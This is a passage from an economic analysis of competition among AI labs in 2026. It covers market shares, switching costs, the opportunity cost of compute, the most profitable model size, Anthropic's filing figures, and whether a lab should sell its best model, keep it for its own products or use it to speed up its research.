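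However, firms mostly added a supplier instead of replacing one. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026), written in February, reports that 16 percent of businesses paid both labs, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Kharazian suggested that different teams might prefer different models, or that firms might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. By October the overlap had grown to at least 28.6 percent of firms, since the two labs' shares added up to 85.4 percent but only 56.8 percent of firms paid for any AI. That is at least half of the firms that buy AI. If they were only trying out a second supplier, most had not yet settled on one.

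Shares of money look quite different. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly report from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, gives these shares of what enterprises spend on model APIs:

| Lab | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

Menlo has an interest in the result, but company revenues roughly support its order of the top two. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, over half of it from enterprises, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Anthropic's was 70 percent higher. But the two companies count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens this way, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its cut, which Futurum Group puts at about 20 cents. If half of Anthropic's sales went through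 cloud companies, and it used OpenAI's method with the same 20-cent cut, their revenues would be almost equal.

Spending can shift between labs faster than customer counts do because a few customers account for most of it. Of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses on Ramp, 80 percent comes from 1 percent of those businesses. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. One of them could move half its work to OpenAI in a week without changing Ramp's adoption figures.

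Most of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Total revenue grew to 13 times its level a year earlier. If the two figures cover similar periods, those customers provide about two thirds of Anthropic's revenue. A better model may therefore bring in more revenue from existing customers, who can use it for new work, than from customers who switch from a rival.

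According to Menlo, open-weight models have 19 percent of enterprise usage but only 4 percent of spending. If usage means tokens, closed models cost about 5.6 times as much per token, close to the sixfold gap that Nagle and Yue found in 2025. In Ramp's data, open models have 1 percent of spending, not counting firms that run them on their own computers. Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which limit what large carriers can charge by much more than their market share would suggest.

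### Consumers

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), and more than a billion by August 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI lost the technical lead and regained at least a share of it. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. A monthly count includes people who use the app only once that month, and a weekly count leaves many of them out, so ChatGPT was probably well ahead.

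Claude has far fewer consumer users than ChatGPT, though the available figures aren't directly comparable. Besides its large accounts, Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers, who brought in an average of roughly $230 each over twelve months, close to the price of a $20-a-month subscription. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so the gap is narrower in revenue than in users.

Developers who buy through a router switch models fastest. Within three weeks of OpenAI's July price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter, while Claude Opus 5 was ninth. Those developers were responding to price rather than quality. Among businesses, Anthropic gained 15 points in about three months, and Google lost more than half its share of API spending in a year. Consumers have barely reacted to changes in the lead. A lab that sells mainly to developers therefore risks losing more from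 a few months in second place than one that sells mainly to the public.

### What slows switching and what speeds it up

Long contracts can hold customers, but they cover little of Anthropic's revenue. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the third quarter. Usage charges make up 79 percent of its revenue, and customers can reduce them by sending their work elsewhere.

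Integration is probably a bigger obstacle to switching. A firm that uses Claude Code can store its own instructions and scripts as reusable "skills" and connect Claude to its internal files and software. If it switched to another lab's agent, it would have to retest all of that. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and retraining them because a rival is three points ahead would make no sense. Still, some of this work carries over to a new supplier. Anthropic's method of connecting models to tools is a published standard, so a connection that a firm builds for Claude can also work with any rival model that supports it.

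For consumers, habit and defaults matter more. Google can put Gemini into its search engine, Chrome browser and Android phones, where people use it without choosing between labs.

Cloud platforms help Anthropic win customers because a company can buy its models without signing a new contract with Anthropic. But the same platforms also make it easier to leave, because they sell other labs' models, including Google's own Gemini on Google Cloud. Routers such as OpenRouter make switching easier still. A firm that already pays two labs can send more work to whichever has the better model that month, without a router or a new contract, and Sacra says that companies often do this.

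Customers sometimes leave a lab for reasons unrelated to quality or price. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Cursor's makers, who also compete with their suppliers, built their own model on top of one of Moonshot's open-weight models.

### Distribution and other complementary assets

In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever has the factories, sales staff and customer relationships needed to sell it, rather than to the inventor. Teece called these complementary assets. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but left the business within a decade, beaten by firms like General Electric that already sold equipment to hospitals. Rivals can easily match an AI model within months, so by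 Teece's argument distribution should decide market shares, and a few weeks' lead should matter very little.

Google is a good test because it has excellent distribution and went seven months between top models. During that gap, the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users. Over roughly the same year, Google's share of enterprise API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent. Its distribution was enough to win consumers without the best model, but it didn't protect Google's share of developer spending. Google's API revenue still more than doubled if API spending grew as fast as Menlo's total for enterprise AI.

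Google may have lost business customers because its models were behind at coding rather than because of its overall rank. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and Artificial Analysis describes coding agents as an area where Google had historically underperformed. Gemini 4 Carbon came within three points of Opus 5.5 on coding agents, so if weaker coding was the reason, Google's share of API spending should start to recover in 2027.

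Microsoft sells software to almost every large company, but it has no leading model of its own and isn't among the three labs that take 95 percent of enterprise API spending. It earns money from other labs' models instead. If OpenAI gets about 20 cents of each dollar of sales through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft keeps the other 80 but has to pay for the computers. This is close to what Teece described, where the company that owns the customer relationship collects much of the money even when customers choose another company's model because it is better.

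Meta is the hardest case for both views to explain. Billions of people use its apps, and its models are competitive. In September its Muse Spark 1.3, running in Meta's own coding tool, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Yet by Menlo's figures, Meta and all the other companies outside the top three together receive only 5 percent of enterprise API spending. This may be partly because Meta had been selling these models for only a few months. Meta may also own the wrong complementary assets for this market, since reaching people on Instagram doesn't do much to help it sell API access to a bank.

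### Better model or better product

Anthropic may gain customers because Claude is the better model or because Claude Code is the better program. Only a better model would give Anthropic a reason to hurry out the next one, because a well-designed coding tool could keep its users even if its model were second best for a few months.

Coding agents offer the best evidence, because labs sell their own and independent companies build theirs on the same models. Menlo reports that sales of the labs' coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. The labs' share therefore rose from under a quarter to about 70 percent. Independent tools could offer Claude and GPT models throughout that period, so the quality of the models can't fully explain the shift. The labs' tools may be better, or the labs may charge less for usage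 through their own subscriptions. The models may also work best in the tools their makers train them with, in which case the model's advantage is partly inseparable from the product's.

SpaceX's recent growth also seems to come more from its products than from having the leading model. The share of Ramp's businesses paying for SpaceX's AI rose by 2.2 points in October, to 6.3 percent, although SpaceX made none of the four models that held first place this fall. Kharazian credits its coding tool and a popular agent. Low prices may also have helped.

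On the other hand, agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. OpenRouter supplies models to many companies' tools, and those tools can't all have improved in the same week, so the new model very likely caused the jump.

To separate the two causes properly, we would need to change one while keeping the other fixed. We can do this for quality with test scores. Artificial Analysis runs some coding tests in a neutral tool and others in each lab's own tool. Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent on FrontierCode in the neutral tool and 56 percent in Claude Code, but these were different versions of the test, so we can't attribute the ten-point difference to Claude Code. Running the same version in both tools would show how much the tool adds.

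Measuring customer behavior requires different data. Cursor's makers know which models their users choose each day, and Anthropic knows how many people use Claude Code. Suppose OpenAI releases a better coding model. If Claude's share inside Cursor falls within weeks but Claude Code keeps its users, then they are staying for the product, and Anthropic can be second for a while without losing them. If Claude Code loses users at the same time, people are switching to get the better model, and Anthropic loses customers each week it stays second.

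## What a lab can afford to serve

A better model wins customers only if the lab has enough computers to run it for them. Large models generally need more computing for each token than small ones, and a lab can't quickly get more computers. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic describes the market for computers as "intensely competitive". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and could put their own needs first. A lab may therefore be unable to sell its best model profitably.

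### What an hour of computing could earn elsewhere

AI models run on accelerators, specialized chips such as Nvidia's GPUs. In the short run a lab has a fixed number of them, so it can't use an hour of chip time spent serving one model to serve another, do research or train. Economists call the value of the best alternative use of that time the opportunity cost.

Imagine a lab with a light model, L, and a better but heavier one, H:

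| Model | Output tokens per accelerator-hour | Price per million | Revenue per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 million | $25 | $250 |
| H | 4 million | $50 | $200 |
| H at a higher price | 4 million | $62.50 | $250 |

H sells for twice as much per token as L, but the lab loses $50 for every hour it moves from L to H. To earn as much from H as from L, it would have to charge $62.50. Some buyers might accept that. If H finishes a job with 40 percent of the tokens L needs, the job costs them the same on either model at that price. If H needs as many tokens as L, only buyers for whom failures are expensive would pay two and a half times as much.

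The example assumes that L's customers could fill every machine. If the lab has 1,000 accelerators and demand for L fills only 800, the other 200 sit idle, and the lab gains by running H on them at $50 or even much less. Accelerators also differ. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that assigns work among them. If H needs the newest chips and L runs well on any of them, the two models compete only for hours on the newest chips.

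A lab might sell H at $50 even when its machines are full. Running H on 100 accelerators for 30 days would cost $3.6 million in lost revenue from L. H might improve the lab's reputation, attract customers who then use L for most of their work, and win projects that stay with the lab for years. But a lab with no spare machines can't serve those extra L customers, so until more machines arrive it can only raise prices or turn people away. Giving up the $3.6 million makes more sense for a lab that expects a lot of new capacity in six months and wants customers ready to use it.

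### GPT-4.5 and the shortages since

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the best-known model that was too expensive to serve widely. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-4.5* that it made the model by scaling up computing and data. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that its list price at release in February 2025 was 30 times that of GPT-4o for input and 15 times for output. Subscribers paying $200 a month got it first, and those paying $20 had to wait until the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Sam Altman said this was because OpenAI had run out of GPUs.

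When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it was unsure whether to keep selling the model to developers. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the company as weighing this "as we balance supporting current capabilities with building future models". Resources used to serve GPT-4.5 could not go toward building new models, and OpenAI soon withdrew it from the API.

But GPT-4.5 wasn't clearly OpenAI's best model. Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, reports that it beat GPT-4o in 57 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the type of question. On one coding test it scored 45 percent, about twice GPT-4o's score, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored 60 percent. OpenAI at first wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours, according to Fortune (2025). Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said that the reasoning model o1 was better on most problems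 (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*, 2025).

Under Mahmood's rule, doubling GPT-4o's success rate couldn't justify a price at least 15 times as high, so GPT-4.5 would probably have sold poorly even if OpenAI had had plenty of machines to run it.

Altman told reporters more directly in August 2025 that OpenAI had better models than the ones it sold but lacked the capacity to offer them. This is what we would expect if the opportunity-cost argument is right. But he didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge how much better the models were, or whether a high enough price would have made them worth serving. He also had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was raising money for data centers.

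Capacity was still short in 2026. Anthropic's limits that spring applied at certain times of day, which makes sense if machines are full in working hours and partly idle at night. A lab can also sell subscribers larger allowances, as Anthropic does with its $100 and $200 plans, or charge for each token. Sacra reports that customers on Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan pay a fee per seat plus API rates for all use.

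Light users are probably the most profitable subscribers. In June, Rolfes guessed that Anthropic kept more than 60 percent of what light users paid after computing costs, but only 15 to 25 percent of what its largest API customers paid. The API figure is hard to reconcile with Rolfes's estimate a month later that serving a frontier model costs about $7 per million output tokens. At that cost, Anthropic would have kept 72 percent of the list price of output from Opus 4.8. Large customers get discounts, but these are probably too small to explain the difference.

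### The most profitable size

Over several years, a lab can buy more machines and choose how large a model to train. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) work out which model size is most profitable for a lab that has no competitors and can buy any amount of computing at a fixed price.

In their model, each customer has a minimum quality below which the AI is no use to them. As quality q rises, it becomes useful to more customers and the lab can charge more. If the lab sells t tokens, the price of each is:

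p = ωf(q) − δt

Here ωf(q) is the highest price at which the lab could sell any tokens, and δ is the amount by which the price must fall to sell one more token. The function f describes how demand rises with quality, and its shape depends on γ (gamma). If γ is −1, each extra unit of quality raises the highest price by the same amount. If γ is 0, each doubling of quality raises it by the same amount, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

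On the cost side, a model with n parameters takes about 6nd operations to train on d tokens of text, and about 2n operations to produce each token it sells. If a dollar buys E operations, the total cost is:

(6nd + 2nt)/E

The lab pays for training once, but a larger model also raises the cost of every token it sells. Quality improves only if the lab increases parameters and training text together, and doubling both raises q by only about 23 percent.

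A lab maximizes profit by selling (ωf(q) − 2n/E)/(2δ) tokens, where ωf(q) is the highest price and 2n/E is the serving cost per token. Its profit before training costs is then proportional to the square of the difference between that price and that cost.

To see what this implies about size, suppose that γ is 0, each doubling of size adds $7 to the highest price, and the smallest model costs $5 per million tokens to serve:

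| Relative size | Highest price | Serving cost | Most profitable price | Profit before training (smallest model = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $5 | $17.50 | 100 |
| 2 | $37 | $10 | $23.50 | 117 |
| 4 | $44 | $20 | $32.00 | 92 |
| 8 | $51 | $40 | $45.50 | 19 |

The size-4 model is better than the size-2 model and sells for more, but the lab earns less from it. The size-8 model has the highest price and the lowest profit. Training costs make large models even less profitable, because they quadruple when size and training text both double. In Mussa and Rosen's analysis, a monopolist always sells its best product, but their monopolist doesn't have to weigh better quality against such large increases in running costs.

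If the price of computing halves, the size-4 model becomes the most profitable before subtracting training costs. A lab might therefore hold back a large model until it is cheaper to run. Hao and Merrill estimate that hardware improves by 37 percent a year, which would halve the cost in a little over two years. Better software can cut costs much faster, as OpenAI's did in July, but a lab that waited for hardware alone would lose any lead it had.

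Hao and Merrill also ask whether labs are spending too much on training. They find that, with γ at 0, the most profitable level of training spending grows at most 4.11-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Hao and Merrill conclude that this is too fast to maximize profit unless γ is about −0.77 or lower, which would mean that buyers' willingness to pay keeps rising almost in proportion to quality.

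This comparison mixes two units, because the 4.11 limit is for dollars and Epoch's figure counts operations. If a dollar buys 37 percent more operations each year, a fivefold increase in operations takes only about 3.65 times as many dollars, which is within the limit. The paper therefore loses its evidence of overspending at γ = 0, although this doesn't show that labs are spending the right amount, since 4.11 is only an upper limit.

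Hao and Merrill leave competition for future work. In their theory, the cost of a token depends only on the model's size, although reasoning models can use many more tokens on the same job. But the theory does show that a lab without rivals could have good commercial reasons not to sell the largest model it can build.

### What Anthropic earns on its computing

We don't know what any lab earns on a particular model, but Anthropic's filing compares its total revenue with its total spending on computing:

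| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

This is a big improvement on the first quarter of 2025, when Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). That is about 40 cents of revenue per dollar of computing.

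Anthropic attributes the third-quarter decline mainly to computing it bought at short notice. This computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If it cost about 50 percent more, that alone would explain the whole fall from 2.08 to 1.72. The $600 million Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts explains at most about a sixth of the fall.

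Anthropic was willing to pay these prices because it already had customers to serve, or research to run, on the machines. From the second quarter to the third, its computing bill grew by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of computing came with about $1.26 of extra revenue. That leaves little to cover salaries and other costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19 to 15 percent.

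In June, before the filing came out, Rolfes subtracted all of Anthropic's computing costs from its revenue and treated the remainder as its gross margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, but Anthropic's computing costs also include training and research. Suppose two labs each take in $2 for every dollar they spend on computing. If the first spends 30 cents of that dollar on serving customers and the second spends 90 cents, their gross margins on computing are 85 and 55 percent. The first lab could increase its profit much more than the second by training less.

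The ratio also excludes salaries, sales costs and everything else Anthropic pays for, and its revenue figure includes the cloud companies' cut of sales. Most importantly for premise 3, the ratio is an average over all models and customers, so it can't show whether an hour spent serving Fable earns more than an hour spent serving Opus.

Anthropic is trying to overcome the shortage with long contracts. By early November it had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the year after September 30, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic's customers have not made comparable commitments to buy from it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the spending commitments could sharply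 reduce margins if demand slows.

These contracts could change how much it costs to hold a model back. While machines are scarce, customers of the older models use all of them, so a lab may lose little by waiting. Once the lab has more machines than its customers need, it has to pay for the idle ones, and a new model that could bring in customers to use them becomes much more valuable. The lab could use the spare machines for research instead, but that brings in no money.

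### Selling part of a lead

A lab that can't afford to serve its best model to everyone can still sell some of that model's capability, for example by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Suppose the lab in the first example uses H to train a medium-sized model, M, which produces 9 million tokens per accelerator-hour and sells for $30 per million. M earns $270 per accelerator-hour, more than either L or H. The lab might then never sell H, but would still earn money from having trained it.

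Cheaper models often perform nearly as well as the flagships, as GPT-6.1 Sol did compared with GPT-6 Astra. Labs rarely explain how they trained their models, so we don't know how much of this came from distillation. The cheaper model usually still falls short on the hardest jobs, so a lab that sells only that model may be withholding the part of its lead that some buyers would pay most for.

A lab can also let customers choose how much effort the model puts into an answer. If H uses 100,000 tokens on a job at high effort and 20,000 at low effort, the same machines can do five times as many jobs at low effort. A lab that charges by the token earns about the same per hour either way, but it can serve more customers at low effort. A lab that charges a flat subscription gains more directly, because each job costs it less and the fee stays the same.

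Labs can also ration their best model by price and timing. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 to its $200-a-month subscribers first, and its discounts for jobs that can wait move work to quieter hours. Similarly, Anthropic charges double for faster answers. A machine usually has to serve fewer customers at once to answer faster, so if it produces half as many tokens per hour, the double price only keeps revenue per hour the same. A lab could also release H to just a few dozen companies, since serving them would take few machines.

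### How long a model has to pay for itself

Suppose H cost $1 billion to train, and the lab runs it on 10,000 accelerators until a better model replaces it 16 weeks later. That is about 27 million accelerator-hours, so the training cost comes to $37 per accelerator-hour, out of $200 of revenue. If the lab waits six weeks to release H and the replacement arrives on the same date, H runs for only ten weeks, and the training cost rises to $60 per accelerator-hour.

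Sixteen weeks is not unusually short. Rolfes wrote in June that benchmark leads have a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but every model that has lost first place on the Artificial Analysis index since September had held it for 36 days or less. But a model can still bring in revenue after it loses first place. The lab also keeps the data and methods it developed, and can use the old model to help train the next one, so a model's own sales don't have to cover its whole training cost.

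Once a lab has trained H, it has already spent the training money, whether or not it releases the model. The cost of waiting depends on what the lab could earn from its machines in the meantime. Suppose buyers would pay $70 per million tokens for H, so that the lab earned $280 per accelerator-hour, or about $2.8 billion over six weeks. The lab could earn $250 per accelerator-hour by serving L on the same machines, so waiting six weeks would cost about $300 million if demand for L kept them full. If rivals took enough of L's customers to leave half the machines idle during those six weeks, waiting would cost about $1.6 billion.

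## Why a lab might keep its best model for itself

Even a lab with plenty of machines to serve its best model might gain more by keeping the model for itself. The lab could use it to build products, speed up its own research, or enter another business, such as trading shares. Keeping the model would also make it harder for imitators to copy. Premise 3 is that selling access to the model earns more than keeping it.

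### Selling a technology or using it

Companies in other industries face the same choice. Union Carbide made plastics and also licensed its manufacturing process to other plastics companies. Critics complained that this lowered profits for the whole industry, including Union Carbide. *Licensing the market for technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 2003) explains why a company might still be right to license its technology to competitors.

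A licence brings in fees but creates a competitor. If the licensor is the only producer, licensing is usually a bad deal, because two competing firms together earn less than one monopolist. If there is already a second producer, some of the new competitor's business comes from that producer, so the licensor collects all the fees but bears only part of the loss.

Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in the working-paper version, write π(N) for what each firm earns when N firms compete. If the licensor can charge a fee equal to the newcomer's whole profit, one licence changes the licensor's profit by:

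2π(N + 1) − π(N)

In a simple textbook case, where identical firms choose how much to produce and a monopolist would earn $100 million, each of N firms earns 400/(N + 1)² million dollars. A monopolist who sells a licence ends up with twice $44.4 million, or $88.9 million, and so loses $11.1 million. With two producers, A and B, who can each sell one licence, the profits are:

| Who sells a licence | A's profit | B's profit |
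|---|---|---|
| Neither | $44.4 million | $44.4 million |
| Only A | $50 million | $25 million |
| Both | $32 million | $32 million |

Each firm earns more by licensing, whatever the other does, but both earn less when they both license than when neither does. Competition therefore pushes firms to license their technology even when it hurts them as a group. A firm that refused would still earn $25 million, compared with $32 million if it licensed.

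Selling access to an AI model is commercially safer than licensing a chemical process because most buyers, such as banks and hospitals, don't compete with the lab. The lab can also refuse particular customers. In 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was in talks to buy the coding startup.

For an AI lab, the condition for selling is roughly:

profit from selling the model > profit lost in the lab's own products + value of the lead given away

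A lab's profit from selling its best model is the extra money it earns compared with selling only its second best, after allowing for what the same machines could earn on other work. Selling the model also gives away some of the lab's lead, because it helps rival researchers and imitators.

Suppose a software company wants to build a coding tool on a lab's best model, and its offer is worth $60 million a month to the lab after computing costs. The tool would take $100 million a month of profit from the lab's own coding agent. If no other model is good enough, the lab should refuse. But if two rivals sell equally good models, the software company will build its tool anyway, and the lab will lose the $100 million a month whether it sells or not. Selling then takes almost no further profit from the lab's own products. It also gives away almost no lead, since anyone who wants to study or copy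 a model of that quality can use a rival's.

Equally good rivals also push the fee down, perhaps from $60 million to $5 million. The lab should still accept it, because refusing would lose the lab $5 million without protecting anything.

Arora and Fosfuri find that firms sell fewer licences when their products differ more, because a licensee then competes mainly with the firm whose technology it uses. If some programmers strongly prefer Claude to GPT, a tool that runs on Claude will take customers mostly from Claude Code. They also find that, other things equal, research labs without products license most. Anthropic is becoming less like such a lab. Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code, told Big Technology in May 2026 that products played a much bigger role in the company than a year earlier.

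### Keeping the model for the lab's own products

In July 2026 Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology that a lab's best strategy depends on the length of its lead. If one or two labs have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high markup, and if the labs are practically tied, they should sell products. A lab with a narrow lead, as he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, might do best to "pull up the ladder" and use its best model to build products that its customers can't match with older models. Kantrowitz thought the labs would end up competing with software companies anyway, and that many of those companies were too slow and too attached to their old products to respond well.

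But a short lead in models gives only a short lead in products. If a rival will match the model in eleven weeks, a product that depends on it has an advantage for only eleven weeks, and useful software often takes longer than that to build and sell. The software companies also aren't limited to the lab's older models, since they can buy access to another lab's newest one.

Kantrowitz's strategy therefore depends on customers staying after the lead is gone. Suppose that keeping a model out of the API costs a lab $300 million, and that each extra user of its own product brings in $100 of profit a month. If those users leave after two and a half months, when a rival catches up, the lab needs 1.2 million of them to break even. If they stay for eighteen months, it needs about 170,000, roughly a third of the number of Deloitte employees with access to Claude. The lower figure is plausible because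 companies seem slower to change products than models.

A long lead makes withholding easier than Kantrowitz suggests. In mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, but the best models from OpenAI and Google both scored higher than Anthropic's next best, Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had kept Fable to itself, it would have been selling only the third-best model on the market. But if Opus had also been ahead of every rival, Anthropic could have sold it at a high markup and kept Fable for its own products.

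Abramovitch (2026) goes further in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* and expects labs to start their own businesses in fields like share trading and drug discovery. Trading is the clearest case because an advantage there loses value when others share it. Suppose a lab's model finds a pricing error that earns $10 million a year. If a second trader gets the same model, competition between them might shrink the total to $5 million, or $2.5 million each. Even if the lab charged the other trader all of that $2.5 million, it would have only $5 million, so it would lose by sharing the model, just as Arora and Fosfuri's monopolist loses by selling a licence.

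Abramovitch puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so it would have to capture about a third of all trading revenue to replace its sales (though trading might need far less computing). It would also need capital, licences and people who know how to manage trading losses. A lab could more easily keep one specialized trading model and sell everything else. Abramovitch cites Anthropic's purchase of the drug-discovery company Coefficient Bio and rumors that the AI company SSI trades with its own models as signs of a shift. But a lab could make such a purchase to use its models while still selling them, and the rumors are weak evidence.

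### Altman's reply, lost revenue and investors

Altman rejected Kantrowitz's idea the same week, calling concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported a similar warning from Altman in August. In October, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with POLITICO, Altman described the question of whether to put AI in the public's hands as OpenAI's most basic disagreement with Anthropic. (Anthropic also sells most of its models to anyone who pays.)

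Altman's position leaves OpenAI more room to restrict access to its models than it seems to. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so OpenAI could put a model "in everyone's hands" through its own product and never sell it to developers, which is close to what Kantrowitz proposed. Altman also said in the October interview that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best, so his commitment evidently allows some delay. Still, OpenAI's many users give it more reason than most companies to keep its models for its own products, so Altman's refusal is a little more informative than the same statement from Anthropic would be.

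Lost revenue is a more serious objection. Kantrowitz concedes that withholding the latest models would likely "demolish" what labs earn from developers. That is probably too strong if the lab keeps selling its older models, but those would have to compete with whatever rivals release. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from usage charges, but we don't know how much of that is at risk. Some of it comes from Anthropic's own products, which business customers also pay for by the token.

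Investors might not tolerate the revenue lost by withholding a model. Evans (2026) wrote in July that the top labs overtake each other every month or two and that none has a clear path to a lasting lead. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), concluded that labs have only a short time to earn good margins on each model and that every week of delay shortens it. Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve a hundred approved companies. His point about data centers is a strong argument against withholding the best models permanently, but a much weaker one against a six-week delay, because the data centers will last for years.

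Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. Ingram (2026) reported in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* that the company had priced them at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. Buyers already knew that growth had slowed sharply in the third quarter, and that didn't scare them off. Giving up sales to developers would test their patience far more. OpenAI hasn't listed yet, and a fall in revenue before it does would lower the price it could get for its shares.

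### A model that speeds up research

The strongest reason to keep a model may be that it helps build the next one. In the extreme case, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because much of research is deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish.

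Anthropic estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work. Both numbers could be well off because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind them.

If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74 percent of the original time, and research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace on the same assumption, Claude would have to do half the work. This estimate is rough because it leaves out both Claude's help with work that people lead and any time Claude has to wait for experiments.

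Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Faster coding can also have a limited effect on a whole project. If writing code takes up a fifth of a project, writing it instantly makes the project only 1.25 times as fast, and time spent checking the code reduces that gain. DeepMind attributed the unusually good results of Gemini 4 Argon to more computing and to organizational investment. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless much changed within weeks or they referred to different things.

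In its stock-market filing, Anthropic treats using AI for research as central to its future. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, is the core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In early November the company warned that it might soon reach this threshold, and on November 10 it told investors that it had done so, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). But Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

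According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had failed to notice some large increases in its research speed at the time. A lab that misses such increases can't say confidently whether a model is worth more used internally or sold. Anthropic added that it doesn't plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible, which limits how much speed it could gain. The admission about missed speed-ups is unlikely to help Anthropic sell shares, which is some reason to believe it, though skeptics might still suspect the company of exaggerating its technology to investors.

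Doubling its pace of progress would be very valuable to a lab if no other lab did the same. In six months it would make a year's progress, so a three-month lead would grow to nine months. But the lab can get this benefit while also selling the model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so one copy can do research while thousands of others serve customers.

Selling would reduce the lab's advantage only if rivals used the model to speed up their own research. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones, though enforcing that may be difficult. A leading lab has most reason to keep its best model from a rival that is a year behind, because that rival could gain a lot from using it. A rival with an equally good model of its own would gain little.

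Research and sales compete for a lab's computing power, as do its different models, but a shortage doesn't require the lab to withhold a model. If it needs more computing power for research, it can raise the model's price until enough customers leave. Those who value the model most will stay, and their payments help fund the research. Without customers, Anthropic would have to raise all its research money from investors.

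### Giving imitators something to copy

Once a model is on sale, rivals can distil it. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

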